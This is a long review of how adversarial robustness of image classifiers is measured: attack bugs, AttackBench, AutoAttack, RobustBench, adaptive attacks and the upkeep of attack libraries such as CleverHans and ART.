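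So the error would not cancel out in a comparison of defences, because it has the largest effect on models with a noisy loss, and a noisy loss can itself make a defence appear robust when it isn't. Both image defences had other evaluation problems too. After fixing all the problems, Pintor and colleagues reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9% for the first defence and from 32% to 0% for the second, but they didn't separate out how much of the fall came from keeping the best image.

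### Six warning signs

The discarded success was one of six failures that Pintor and colleagues described. For each, they devised an indicator, an automated test that can run during an attack.

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use an approximation for that part |
| Noise makes the gradient misleading | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over many random variations |
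| The code discards a success | The model gets the last image right but got an earlier one wrong | Return the best image |
| The attack stops too early | The best loss is still improving noticeably during the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack targets a simplified copy of the model | The result fools the copy but not the real model | Attack the whole model, including the defence |
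| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues reproduced the original evaluations of seven published defences, checked which indicators were active and applied the matching remedies. The defences' robust accuracies were between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and at most 9% under the repaired ones.

Two of these evaluations had used a version of PGD that left out the sign operation, so very small gradients led to very small steps and the attack hardly changed the input. In one case, restoring the sign and increasing the number of steps from 50 to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 77% to 1%. In the other, similar repairs and a better loss lowered it from 75% to 3%. Four of the paper's authors had helped to create the second defence, and nobody had broken it before. A third evaluation had used too few steps,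 and increasing the number from 10 to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 48% to 0%.

Researchers already knew that six of the seven evaluations were wrong, so the experiment mostly shows that the indicators detect known mistakes. It provides less evidence about how often they raise false alarms. No indicator flagged either of the two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound, which is encouraging, but two evaluations are a very small sample.

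The indicators flagged many more problems with the attacks on six other published models, five of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. For each of the six, an attack with no limit on the perturbation failed on at least two of the ten test images, so the search must have got stuck. Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. That seems a fair judgement of the attacks, but showing that the models are weaker than their published figures would require finding the missing adversarial examples within the permitted perturbation budget.

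Even if no indicator is active, a stronger attack may still succeed, just as a program that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

### Running every version on equal terms

The indicators are useful for debugging one evaluation at a time, but they don't help a researcher choose which of five versions of an attack to install. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from the attacks' original code and from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib. It ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, leaving out of the ImageNet tests any attacks that had done badly on CIFAR-10. It reports a total of 815 configurations, although its breakdown adds up to 650.

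They left the attacks' code unchanged and, with few exceptions, kept the default settings, to measure what a user would get by installing and running the software. Each attack had a query budget of 2,000 passes per image, counting both forward and backward passes, which allows 1,000 steps if each step needs one forward and one backward pass.

To enforce a query budget without editing the attack, Cinà and colleagues put the model inside a wrapper that the attack can call like an ordinary model. The wrapper counts each forward and backward pass for each image. Once an image has used its 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct label regardless of the model's real prediction and replaces the gradient with zeros. The attack can keep running without crashing, but it gets no more information from the model about that image. Images in the same batch that still have queries left continue as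 normal.

The wrapper also stores the best adversarial example that each attack finds and scores that one, which removes the last-point error from the comparison. Someone who calls the same library directly may therefore get a worse result than its AttackBench score.

Cinà and colleagues compared PGD and other fixed-budget attacks with attacks that look for the smallest perturbation. To do this, they ran the fixed-budget attacks up to ten times on each image with different values of ε. They doubled ε when an attack failed and halved it when it succeeded. Once they had one value that worked and one that didn't, they narrowed the gap between them. The 2,000 queries had to cover all ten runs, leaving about 100 steps for each.

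### The optimality score

The result for each image is a distance, the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found. These distances determine a curve of robust accuracy against ε. A better attack finds smaller perturbations, so its curve drops sooner and has less area under it.

Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with an imaginary best attack, a\*, which for every image has the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks achieved. The optimality of attack a on one model is

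$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{a^*}}$$

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the largest budget considered, and A is the area under an attack's curve from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds leaves the accuracy at ρ throughout, so its area is ρε₀ and it scores 0. An attack that matches the smallest distance on every image scores 1, or 100%. The overall score is the average over the models.

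Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, so ρ = 1, and ε₀ is 10. Attack A finds perturbations of size 2, 4 and 5 and fails on the fourth image. Attack B finds 3, 3, 8 and 6. For images the model initially classifies correctly, the area under the curve is the average distance, with a failure counted as ε₀, which gives 5.25 for A and 5 for B. Taking the smaller distance for each image gives 2, 3, 5 and 6, with an average of 4. A's optimality is therefore (10 − 5.25)/(10 − 4), or 79%, and B's is 5/6, or 83%. B scores higher, although A found the smaller perturbation for two of the four images.

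### How far versions of the same attack differ

APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, showed some of the widest gaps between implementations. The table also includes BIM, which is essentially PGD without the random start, and FMN, which looks for the smallest perturbation. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images.

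| Attack and norm | Dataset | Higher optimality | Lower optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| APGD, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| APGD, ℓ2 | ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| APGD, ℓ∞ | ImageNet | AdvLib, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |
| FMN, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | Original code, about 89% | Foolbox, about 54% |
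| BIM, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, about 88% | ART, 22.6% |

The approximate figures are average scores across the five CIFAR-10 models. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues credit the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the individual model scores for AdvLib's version average about 81%.

The fall from 90.9% to 26% is the most striking figure in the benchmark. ART's version scored badly because its perturbations were much larger than they needed to be. It still found adversarial examples for nearly 99% of images when the perturbation could be any size.

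Cinà and colleagues traced this in the code to a default setting. ART's version starts from five random points instead of the original's one. Five starts at the same ε can use up to 1,000 of the 2,000 queries in one round of the search, so the queries run out before the search reaches the smaller values of ε.

If that explanation is right, ART's code may still be correct. At one fixed ε with no query limit, making five attempts at each image should strengthen the attack. The low score comes from combining ART's default with AttackBench's search and query budget. Rerunning ART's version with a single start would show whether the setting accounts for the whole gap. The finding still matters for comparing attacks, because two programs with the same name, each run with its default settings, used their queries very differently.

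On ImageNet, the original code did badly. It used the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers, while AdvLib's version used a loss based on differences between the model's raw scores. If this explanation is right, the choice of loss alone accounts for the gap between 39.1% and 97%. Agreement with the original code therefore doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

AdvLib's choice of loss isn't always better either, and any single default will be wrong for some models. When Pintor and colleagues tried APGD with both losses, cross-entropy left one defence with 99% robust accuracy, while the other loss reduced it to zero. On another defence, cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to 3% and the other loss only to 68%.

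Some implementations also do the same calculation less efficiently. An attack may need the gradient of the difference between two of the model's scores. It can subtract the scores first and make one backward pass, or compute each score's gradient separately and subtract those, which takes two passes. Cinà and colleagues found the slower method in versions of two attacks, FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both methods give the same gradient, but the slower one allows fewer steps within a fixed query budget.

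A library's version can also closely match the original attack for one norm but not another. Foolbox's FMN scored the same as the original code, or nearly the same, for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10. It was 35 points behind for ℓ2 and crashed for ℓ0 perturbations, which change as few pixels as possible.

### Crashes and silent failures

That crash was one of five programming errors that Cinà and colleagues list. The original code for an attack called BB crashed if none of its starting images fooled the model. The Torchattacks version of DeepFool could fail on a batch of images because it looked up a class number that didn't exist. The same library's FAB crashed for the ℓ1 norm because it had no code for that case. ART's JSMA had no untargeted mode, in which any wrong label counts as a success, though this is perhaps more a missing feature than an error. The projection step in Foolbox's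 FMN used an index beyond the end of an array.

Errors like these waste time, but they rarely lead to a false claim about robustness, because the user sees an error message instead of a number. The detailed results from Cinà and colleagues show a much more dangerous fault. When they ran the Torchattacks version of APGD on batches of images, it stopped after one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 model was 5.2%, presumably from images that the model already misclassified. A researcher who trusted that result would conclude that the undefended model was about 95% robust. The same code ranked at the top when it was run on one image at a time.

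The benchmark reports an optimality of 66% for the batched version on that model under the ℓ2 norm, but by the formula, an attack that changes no images should score zero. The figure looks wrong unless the scoring code handles such cases specially.

### What a high score leaves open

Optimality measures the distance to the best result in the collection, and the true smallest perturbation may be smaller. If someone adds attack C to the invented case above, and it finds perturbations of 1, 1, 2 and 2, the average for a\* falls from 4 to 1.5. A's score then drops from 79% to 56%, although neither A nor the model has changed. If every attack in the collection misses the same adversarial examples, all of them can score well while the model's robustness is badly overstated.

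This matters in practice for one of the nine models, a k-winners-take-all network, which is the type with the jumpy loss. Cinà and colleagues included it to see how attacks cope with misleading gradients. AdvLib's APGD had an optimality score of 95.8% on it for both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. But when Pintor and colleagues attacked a network of this type, APGD left it with 28% or 35% robust accuracy, depending on the loss. An attack that averaged the gradient over many nearby points lowered that to 9%. An attack can therefore have a near-perfect optimality score and still miss many of the adversarial examples that an adaptive attack would find.

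AttackBench's scores also cover only untargeted attacks on image classifiers. Its models and test images are public, so a developer could tune an attack to them or store the answers in the code. Cinà and colleagues suggest rerunning attacks on a hidden set of images to catch this.

Within those limits, versions from AdvLib, Foolbox and the original authors tended to rank highest, and attacks that shrink their step size during the run generally did better than those that keep it fixed. But no attack reached 100% across the models for any norm. Each one missed some small perturbation that another found, so running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image gives a stricter test than any single attack in the collection.

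## AutoAttack and RobustBench: a standard attack that was widely adopted

AutoAttack runs four attacks on a model and counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it because people who proposed defences kept testing them with weak or badly tuned attacks. Carlini and colleagues had published guidelines for such tests a year earlier, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could overestimate robustness. They thought this was because every test still needed tuning by hand. The best step size, number of iterations and loss for PGD differ between models, while AutoAttack fixes all of these in advance.

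### How APGD sets its step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps search quickly but overshoot good points, while small ones may never leave the area where the attack started. Croce and Hein observed that at most step sizes, PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations, so running it longer hardly helps.

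APGD begins with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds (here the attack tries to raise the loss):

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

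After halving the step size, APGD continues from the best image found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early gaps are long so that the attack can explore, and a longer run stretches the whole schedule. To keep its step size at iteration 41, the attack must have raised the loss in at least 15 of the previous 19 steps. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which gives the attack some momentum. At the end, APGD returns the best image from the whole run, so it avoids the error that Pintor and colleagues later found in four libraries' versions of PGD.

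The 75% threshold, the checkpoints and the momentum are still parameters. Croce and Hein call the attack "parameter-free" because they chose these values once and kept them for every model.

They compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of iterations. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that was most often the best of the six.

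### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Let z_i be the model's raw score for class i, p_i the probability it gives that class, and y the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. The computer may round the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

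A model can become this confident without becoming more robust. Suppose its raw scores are 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 5 for "fox", which makes the probability of "cat" about 88%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but it brings the probability of "cat" so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry in the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same PGD attack much more effective.

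Their alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, "logits" being another name for the raw scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here m is the highest score of any wrong class, s₁ is the highest score overall and s₃ is the third highest. In the example, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it, because the factor cancels out. The loss stays between −1 and 0 while the model is right, so an attack that raises it above zero has fooled the model.

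APGD with this loss reduced the average robust accuracy of the 43 models to 48.5%, 5.5 points lower than with cross-entropy. An older loss that uses the difference in scores without dividing it did almost as well on average, at 49.5%, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. The attack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. The loss's denominator also includes the fourth-highest score, so it can't be used on a model with only two classes, such as a malware detector.

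### Four attacks with different weaknesses

| Attack | How it searches | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Raises the standard training loss | One run of 100 iterations |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class | Nine classes, 100 iterations each |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | Nine classes, 100 iterations each |
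| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

Croce and Hein chose attacks that fail in different circumstances. Square Attack uses no gradient, so distorting gradients does not affect it. The table below gives robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 models: Mądry's, a k-winners-take-all network, and defences by Atzmon, Chan, Pang and their colleagues.

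| Model | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Chan | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

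Someone who tested Pang's model with cross-entropy alone would have reported almost 90% robust accuracy, although its actual robust accuracy is zero. FAB failed completely on the k-winners-take-all network, where Square Attack did best. APGD with DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. Robust accuracy against all four combined can be lower than against any one of them, because different attacks break different images.

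AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so weak models take less time to test. For one large CIFAR-10 network, the full test took almost 12 hours on a single graphics processor. The random parts of the procedure hardly affect the result. Over four repeats on each of four models, the standard deviation was below 0.02 percentage points.

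### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence fell from 64% to zero. The exception had originally been evaluated using PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which gave a figure 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

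They tested defences with random components separately, using a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. All nine results fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The new figures also changed the ranking. One defence had reported 66.9% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's model, but under AutoAttack it had 26.9% and Mądry's had 44.0%. Anyone who had built on that defence in the meantime because of its higher reported figure would have been working on the weaker method.

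The comparison is imperfect. A few papers had tested only part of the test set, Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the models, and several authors did not reply or could not supply a model. But these problems could not explain drops of 30 points.

It is harder to establish how far AutoAttack's own figures are from the true robust accuracy. One MNIST model is proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so its error was at most 0.64 percentage points. That is reassuring, but the model was trained specifically to make such proofs possible, and other models may be harder to attack well.

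### From an attack to a public leaderboard

A one-time re-evaluation soon goes out of date. Croce and Hein kept a table of results next to their code, and in October 2020 it grew into RobustBench, a public leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Earlier projects had struggled to stay current. Two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, covered only the defences that existed at their deadlines. The RobustML website collected claims about defences and relied on volunteers to attack them, but too few did. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, so each defence gets a serious test even if no volunteer attacks it.

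The leaderboard fixes the perturbation budgets. For ℓ∞ perturbations, ε is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet. Testing on all of ImageNet would take too long, so all evaluations use the same 5,000 images. The leaderboard also has rankings for ℓ2 perturbations and for ordinary image damage such as blur and noise.

To enter, authors need a public paper and must send the maintainers their trained model, though they don't have to publish the model. The maintainers then run the attack themselves, so the measurement isn't made by people who hope for a high number. They may temporarily list an author's own AutoAttack figure, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if they never receive the model.

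Three restrictions keep out models that AutoAttack cannot test reliably. A model's gradients must not be zero almost everywhere, which happens if the model rounds its inputs. The model must give the same answer every time it sees the same image. It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, as some defences do to clean up the image, because computing gradients through the loop takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these types often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the restrictions could discourage research on such defences, and they promised to relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist.

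The leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the model's accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other gives the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, including attacks outsiders designed for that model. If somebody develops a standard attack that consistently beats AutoAttack on many models with a similar amount of computation, the maintainers will make it the new default.

AutoAttack also gives a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack uses random search, which should find few adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed, so a drop this large suggests the gradients are misleading. The k-winners-take-all network triggered the warning. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, the network's robust accuracy fell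 from 18.5% to 7.4%.

RobustBench also shares more than 80 of the models in its Model Zoo, and users can download and load one with two lines of code. Before this, people usually tested new attacks on the same two well-known defences. The best three attacks on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model were less than 0.1 points apart, so their results were little help in predicting which would do best on other models.

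All this was cheap to run. GitHub hosted the website and code for free, storage for the models cost $2 a month, and the evaluations ran on machines the research groups already had. The work mainly took the researchers' time, which the maintenance plan does not mention.

### RobustBench in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is still the usual reference point. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* also points out that the leaderboard has no ordinary models for comparison, so readers can't easily see how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

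The project seems to have slowed down. As of August 2025, its code had last been updated in March of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms. The RobustBench website still gave the same round numbers in 2025 as the 2021 paper, with more than 120 evaluations and more than 80 shared models. It also still invited people to submit better attacks.

The top scores have risen slowly. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 model had 66.56% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The best model had 71.07% in a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024, which Carlini included in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models. AutoAttack's figure for that model was the same as the best known figure. Either AutoAttack is hard to beat on such models, or nobody had submitted a serious attempt.

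### Defences that a fixed attack cannot test

Because everyone knows what a fixed attack will do, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states this as an informal theorem that applies to any attack.

For example, a developer could round an undefended network's final scores to whole numbers. The network would make nearly the same decisions as before, but tiny changes to the image would no longer change the scores, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and useless to APGD and FAB. Square Attack does not need gradients, but most of its random changes would leave the rounded scores the same, so it would get little guidance. An attacker who read the code would remove the rounding step from a copy of the model, attack that copy and then use the resulting images on the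 original.

RobustBench's entry rules would exclude this model because its gradients are zero. But the rules only cover tricks that somebody has already noticed, and not every such defence is deliberate. If researchers try many ideas and keep the ones that do well against AutoAttack, they may unintentionally select ideas that make the attack fail without making the model more robust.

Tramèr and colleagues showed how often careful researchers miss such problems. They chose a varied set of 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and broke them all. Nearly all the original researchers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had borrowed an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not tailored it to their own. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all 13 defences, and the developers of 12 confirmed the results.

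One of the 13 defenses tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and measuring how the model's scores change. PGD tends to produce images that the model classifies with unusually high confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation produce images so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise changes the label. The detector looks for both signs, and its reported detection rate was 71% at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack would be a poor test of this detector because two of its attacks, APGD and FAB, produce these two kinds of image.

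Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that picture's. The model then treated the input much like a normal image of the wrong class. The detector caught only 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a more elaborate version that used ten sources of noise. When the team also averaged over the noise while searching, the detector caught none, and the attack fooled the classifier every time.

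Another defence had a separate detector for each class, and its developers had tested it with their own adaptive attack. The attack was designed to raise the scores of the detectors for all the incorrect classes at once, but only the detector for the predicted class could reject the image, so the attack wasted perturbation budget on the others. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, and robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for the other.

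The attacks used well-known methods, usually in a simpler form than those in the original papers. The skill lay in reading the defence's code, working out which part mattered, and writing a loss that rises only when the attack is getting closer to success. That last step makes adaptive attacks hard to package. A tool can include a good optimiser, but someone still has to define success for a defence that did not exist when the tool was released. Once people start reusing a particular adaptive attack, it becomes another fixed attack. Tramèr and colleagues asked readers not to treat theirs as templates.

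They also compared their results with AutoAttack's. On two of the four defences that both projects tested, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the adaptive attacks broke the defences completely. Several of the 13 defences detect and reject adversarial examples, and AutoAttack can't be applied directly to those.

### The case for a minimum test

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as "the minimal test for any new defense", and the evidence for that claim is strong. Running it before publication would have revealed 13 large overestimates of robustness among the 49 models, without anyone having to design a new attack. Adaptive attacks take an expert a lot of time, and RobustML's experience suggests that volunteers will not supply enough of them.

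A fixed attack can do well even on unusual defences. ME-Net, one of the 13 defences, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its robust accuracy to 15% in its plain form and 32% when combined with adversarial training. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models reduced it to 18% and 26%, respectively. These results are clearly in the same range, and the small differences mean little because the two teams may not have tested the same trained networks.

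Both groups see value in standard and adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues describe the two as complementary and cite the work on adaptive attacks as a reason for their entry restrictions. Tramèr and colleagues want authors to include a standard attack too, though in an appendix. The remaining dispute is over how much a good AutoAttack score should count. It is fairly good evidence of robustness for an ordinary network with adversarial training, like most of the leaders on RobustBench. If a defence uses a detector, a clean-up step or some other new mechanism, a good score shows only that the easiest attacks fail.

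### Can software adapt the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues predicted that no automated tool would ever be able to test every defence thoroughly. Some researchers have tried to automate part of the work. According to its abstract on Wizwand, a website that collects research papers, the A³ attack adjusts itself to the model during the run. For example, it uses statistics from the search to identify images that seem too hard to attack and stops running iterations on them. On nearly 50 defended models, A³ reached lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. It also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams.

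That makes A³ a better standard attack, and perhaps a candidate to replace AutoAttack under RobustBench's rule. But deciding how to allocate iterations is much easier than noticing that a detector makes the usual loss useless. To notice that, a program would have to read the defence's code, form a hypothesis about why attacks fail, and write a new attack to test it. The informal theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to attacks that are fixed before the defence exists. A program that wrote a different attack for each defence would be doing the same job as Tramèr and colleagues, and could be judged by how well it did that job.

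### Surviving without upkeep

AutoAttack's main branch has had no commits since 2023, and Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues class it as inactive in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026). Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* entry lists 22 open issues. But people still use it. It gained 74 stars on GitHub in 2025, down from 184 in 2021, and in 2026 HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack* still had instructions for running it, written for users of another robustness library.

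This is partly because AutoAttack needs very little from the software around it. A user of PyTorch, the most common machine-learning library in this field, supplies the norm, the value of ε, and a function that takes images and returns scores. The attack code doesn't depend on the model's internal structure, so it usually works on a new type of network without changes.

There are also good reasons to keep a standard attack the same, since any improvement would make new results incomparable with old ones. This happened with AutoAttack in August 2020, when Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted versions of DLR and FAB with targeted ones. Two results from that year can therefore both be labeled "AutoAttack" but come from different sets of attacks. A general library has more reason to change, because users expect it to add new attacks as they appear.

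RobustBench took over much of the work that needs regular attention. It loads the models and datasets, and its leaderboard replaced the results table in AutoAttack's repository, which Croce and Hein stopped updating in 2021. The same ImageNet model's accuracy varied by up to 0.16 points across versions of PyTorch and its image library, so RobustBench's maintainers specified exact versions of both. This keeps results consistent but makes the benchmark depend on aging software.

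None of these features would have helped if the code had been wrong. DEEPSEC's code has also stayed unchanged, and its errors remain. AutoAttack's code was sound when development stopped, and thousands of lines of later research have relied on the same few settings.

AutoAttack's remaining faults are now difficult to fix for everyone who uses it. It decides whether an image is adversarial from a single run of the model, which is unreliable if the model's outputs vary at random. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *AutoAttackFix*, found this problem while studying defences that clean up images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They corrected it in their own copy of the code for a paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but anyone who installs the original still gets the old behaviour. Users who get the attack through another library face a different risk. Cinà and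 colleagues warn that libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and in AttackBench, ART's version of APGD did far worse than the original.

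## CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: how backing affects a library's life

AutoAttack needs little upkeep because it does one job and depends on little other software. A general attack library offers dozens of attacks for several machine-learning frameworks, and somebody has to adapt it whenever a framework changes. CleverHans, the first widely used library of this kind, appeared in 2016 and has had no commits (saved changes to its code) since 2023. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM launched in 2018, was still receiving commits in December 2025. ART's developers had the backing of a large company, a software foundation and the US military, but the evidence that money explains the difference is weaker than it looks.

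### CleverHans: from OpenAI to a university lab

CleverHans is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. The documentation for version 1.0.0 lists its maintainers as Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, and Nicolas Papernot and Ryan Sheatsley at Pennsylvania State University. By 2018 the library had 11 attacks. The support Papernot and colleagues acknowledge was for research, and included a Google fellowship for Papernot and sponsorship from the US Army Research Laboratory.

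CleverHans's maintainers wanted results from different papers to be comparable, so they adopted an unusual rule about version numbers. Most projects raise the first number only when they change how other programs must call the software. The maintainers promised to also raise it when they fixed a bug that had affected a benchmark result. If a correction lifted an attack's success rate from 60% to 72%, for example, version 4 would become version 5, and readers would know not to compare results from the two versions.

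Early versions of CleverHans ran on TensorFlow 1. Google then released TensorFlow 2, which was incompatible, and many researchers moved to PyTorch. According to CleverHans Lab's *Releases*, version 3.1.0 was the last to support TensorFlow 1 and Python 2. Version 4.0.0, from 2021, has separate code for PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX, another Google framework. Supporting an attack in all three means writing it three times, and an error in one copy may need fixing in the others.

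The people in charge changed as well. CleverHans moved from OpenAI's GitHub account to TensorFlow's, and then to that of the CleverHans Lab, which Papernot leads at the University of Toronto. Ecosyste.ms lists 130 code contributors, but Goodfellow and Papernot together made half of the 2,476 commits. The repository's README now lists another lab member as the contact.

The CleverHans maintainers discourage new tutorials in their README because "every line of code requires ongoing testing and maintenance indefinitely". They also describe the library as under continual development, but nobody had committed code in the year before Ecosyste.ms collected its figures in 2025. The newest versions on their list of tested software, such as PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4, date from 2020. The latest release was still version 4.0.0, one of the versions whose PGD attack discards some of the successful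 adversarial examples it finds. Under the maintainers' own rule, fixing this would have required a version 5.

CleverHans Lab is still active. It thanks its sponsors and presents its latest research, on computer worms that use AI agents, on its *Our mission* page. Work on the library therefore probably did not stop for lack of money. More likely, the lab's members had moved on to other questions, which maintaining an old library did not help to answer.

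### Foolbox, a smaller university library

Foolbox, which began in 2017 at the University of Tübingen, went through a similar rewrite. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, 2020) presented the third version, which runs directly on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX and is much faster than the first two. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository's funding link leads to the personal PayPal page of Jonas Rauber, Foolbox's first author.

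In August 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues compared these libraries with 25 other robustness tools, using data from 21 January. GitHub users star projects to bookmark them, so new stars are a rough sign of current interest.

| | CleverHans | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commit | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 |
| Last commit | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Commits | 3,203 | 1,711 | 13,057 |
| Contributors | 108 | 32 | 109 |
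| Attacks | 18 | 55 | 74 |
| Total stars | 6,402 | 2,936 | 5,784 |
| New stars in 2019 | 972 | 501 | 614 |
| New stars in 2025 | 221 | 151 | 837 |

CleverHans had the most stars of all 28 tools, but it received most of them years ago. It had nearly the same number of contributors as ART. Having many contributors evidently does not keep a library maintained if most of them submit one improvement and leave.

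### ART: from IBM to the Linux Foundation

IBM paid staff to work on ART from the beginning, and some of their work was plain engineering. The JSMA attack changes a small share of an image's pixels, picking them two at a time. Searching every pair in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would cover about 11 billion pairs. *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* explains that the best pair corresponds to the two largest entries of the gradient, so the search time now grows in proportion to the size of the image instead of its square. This improvement would not have merited a paper of its own, but it made the attack practical on large images.

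The team also aimed ART at a wider group of users. Version 1.0, in 2019, extended the library from neural networks to older kinds of model and from images to other data, including tables. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, this was especially for businesses, whose data is often in tables. ART now works with TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and several other frameworks. It covers attacks that look for adversarial examples, corrupt a model's training data, copy a model through its answers, or extract private information from it. This range makes ART useful to more people than CleverHans, but much more work to maintain.

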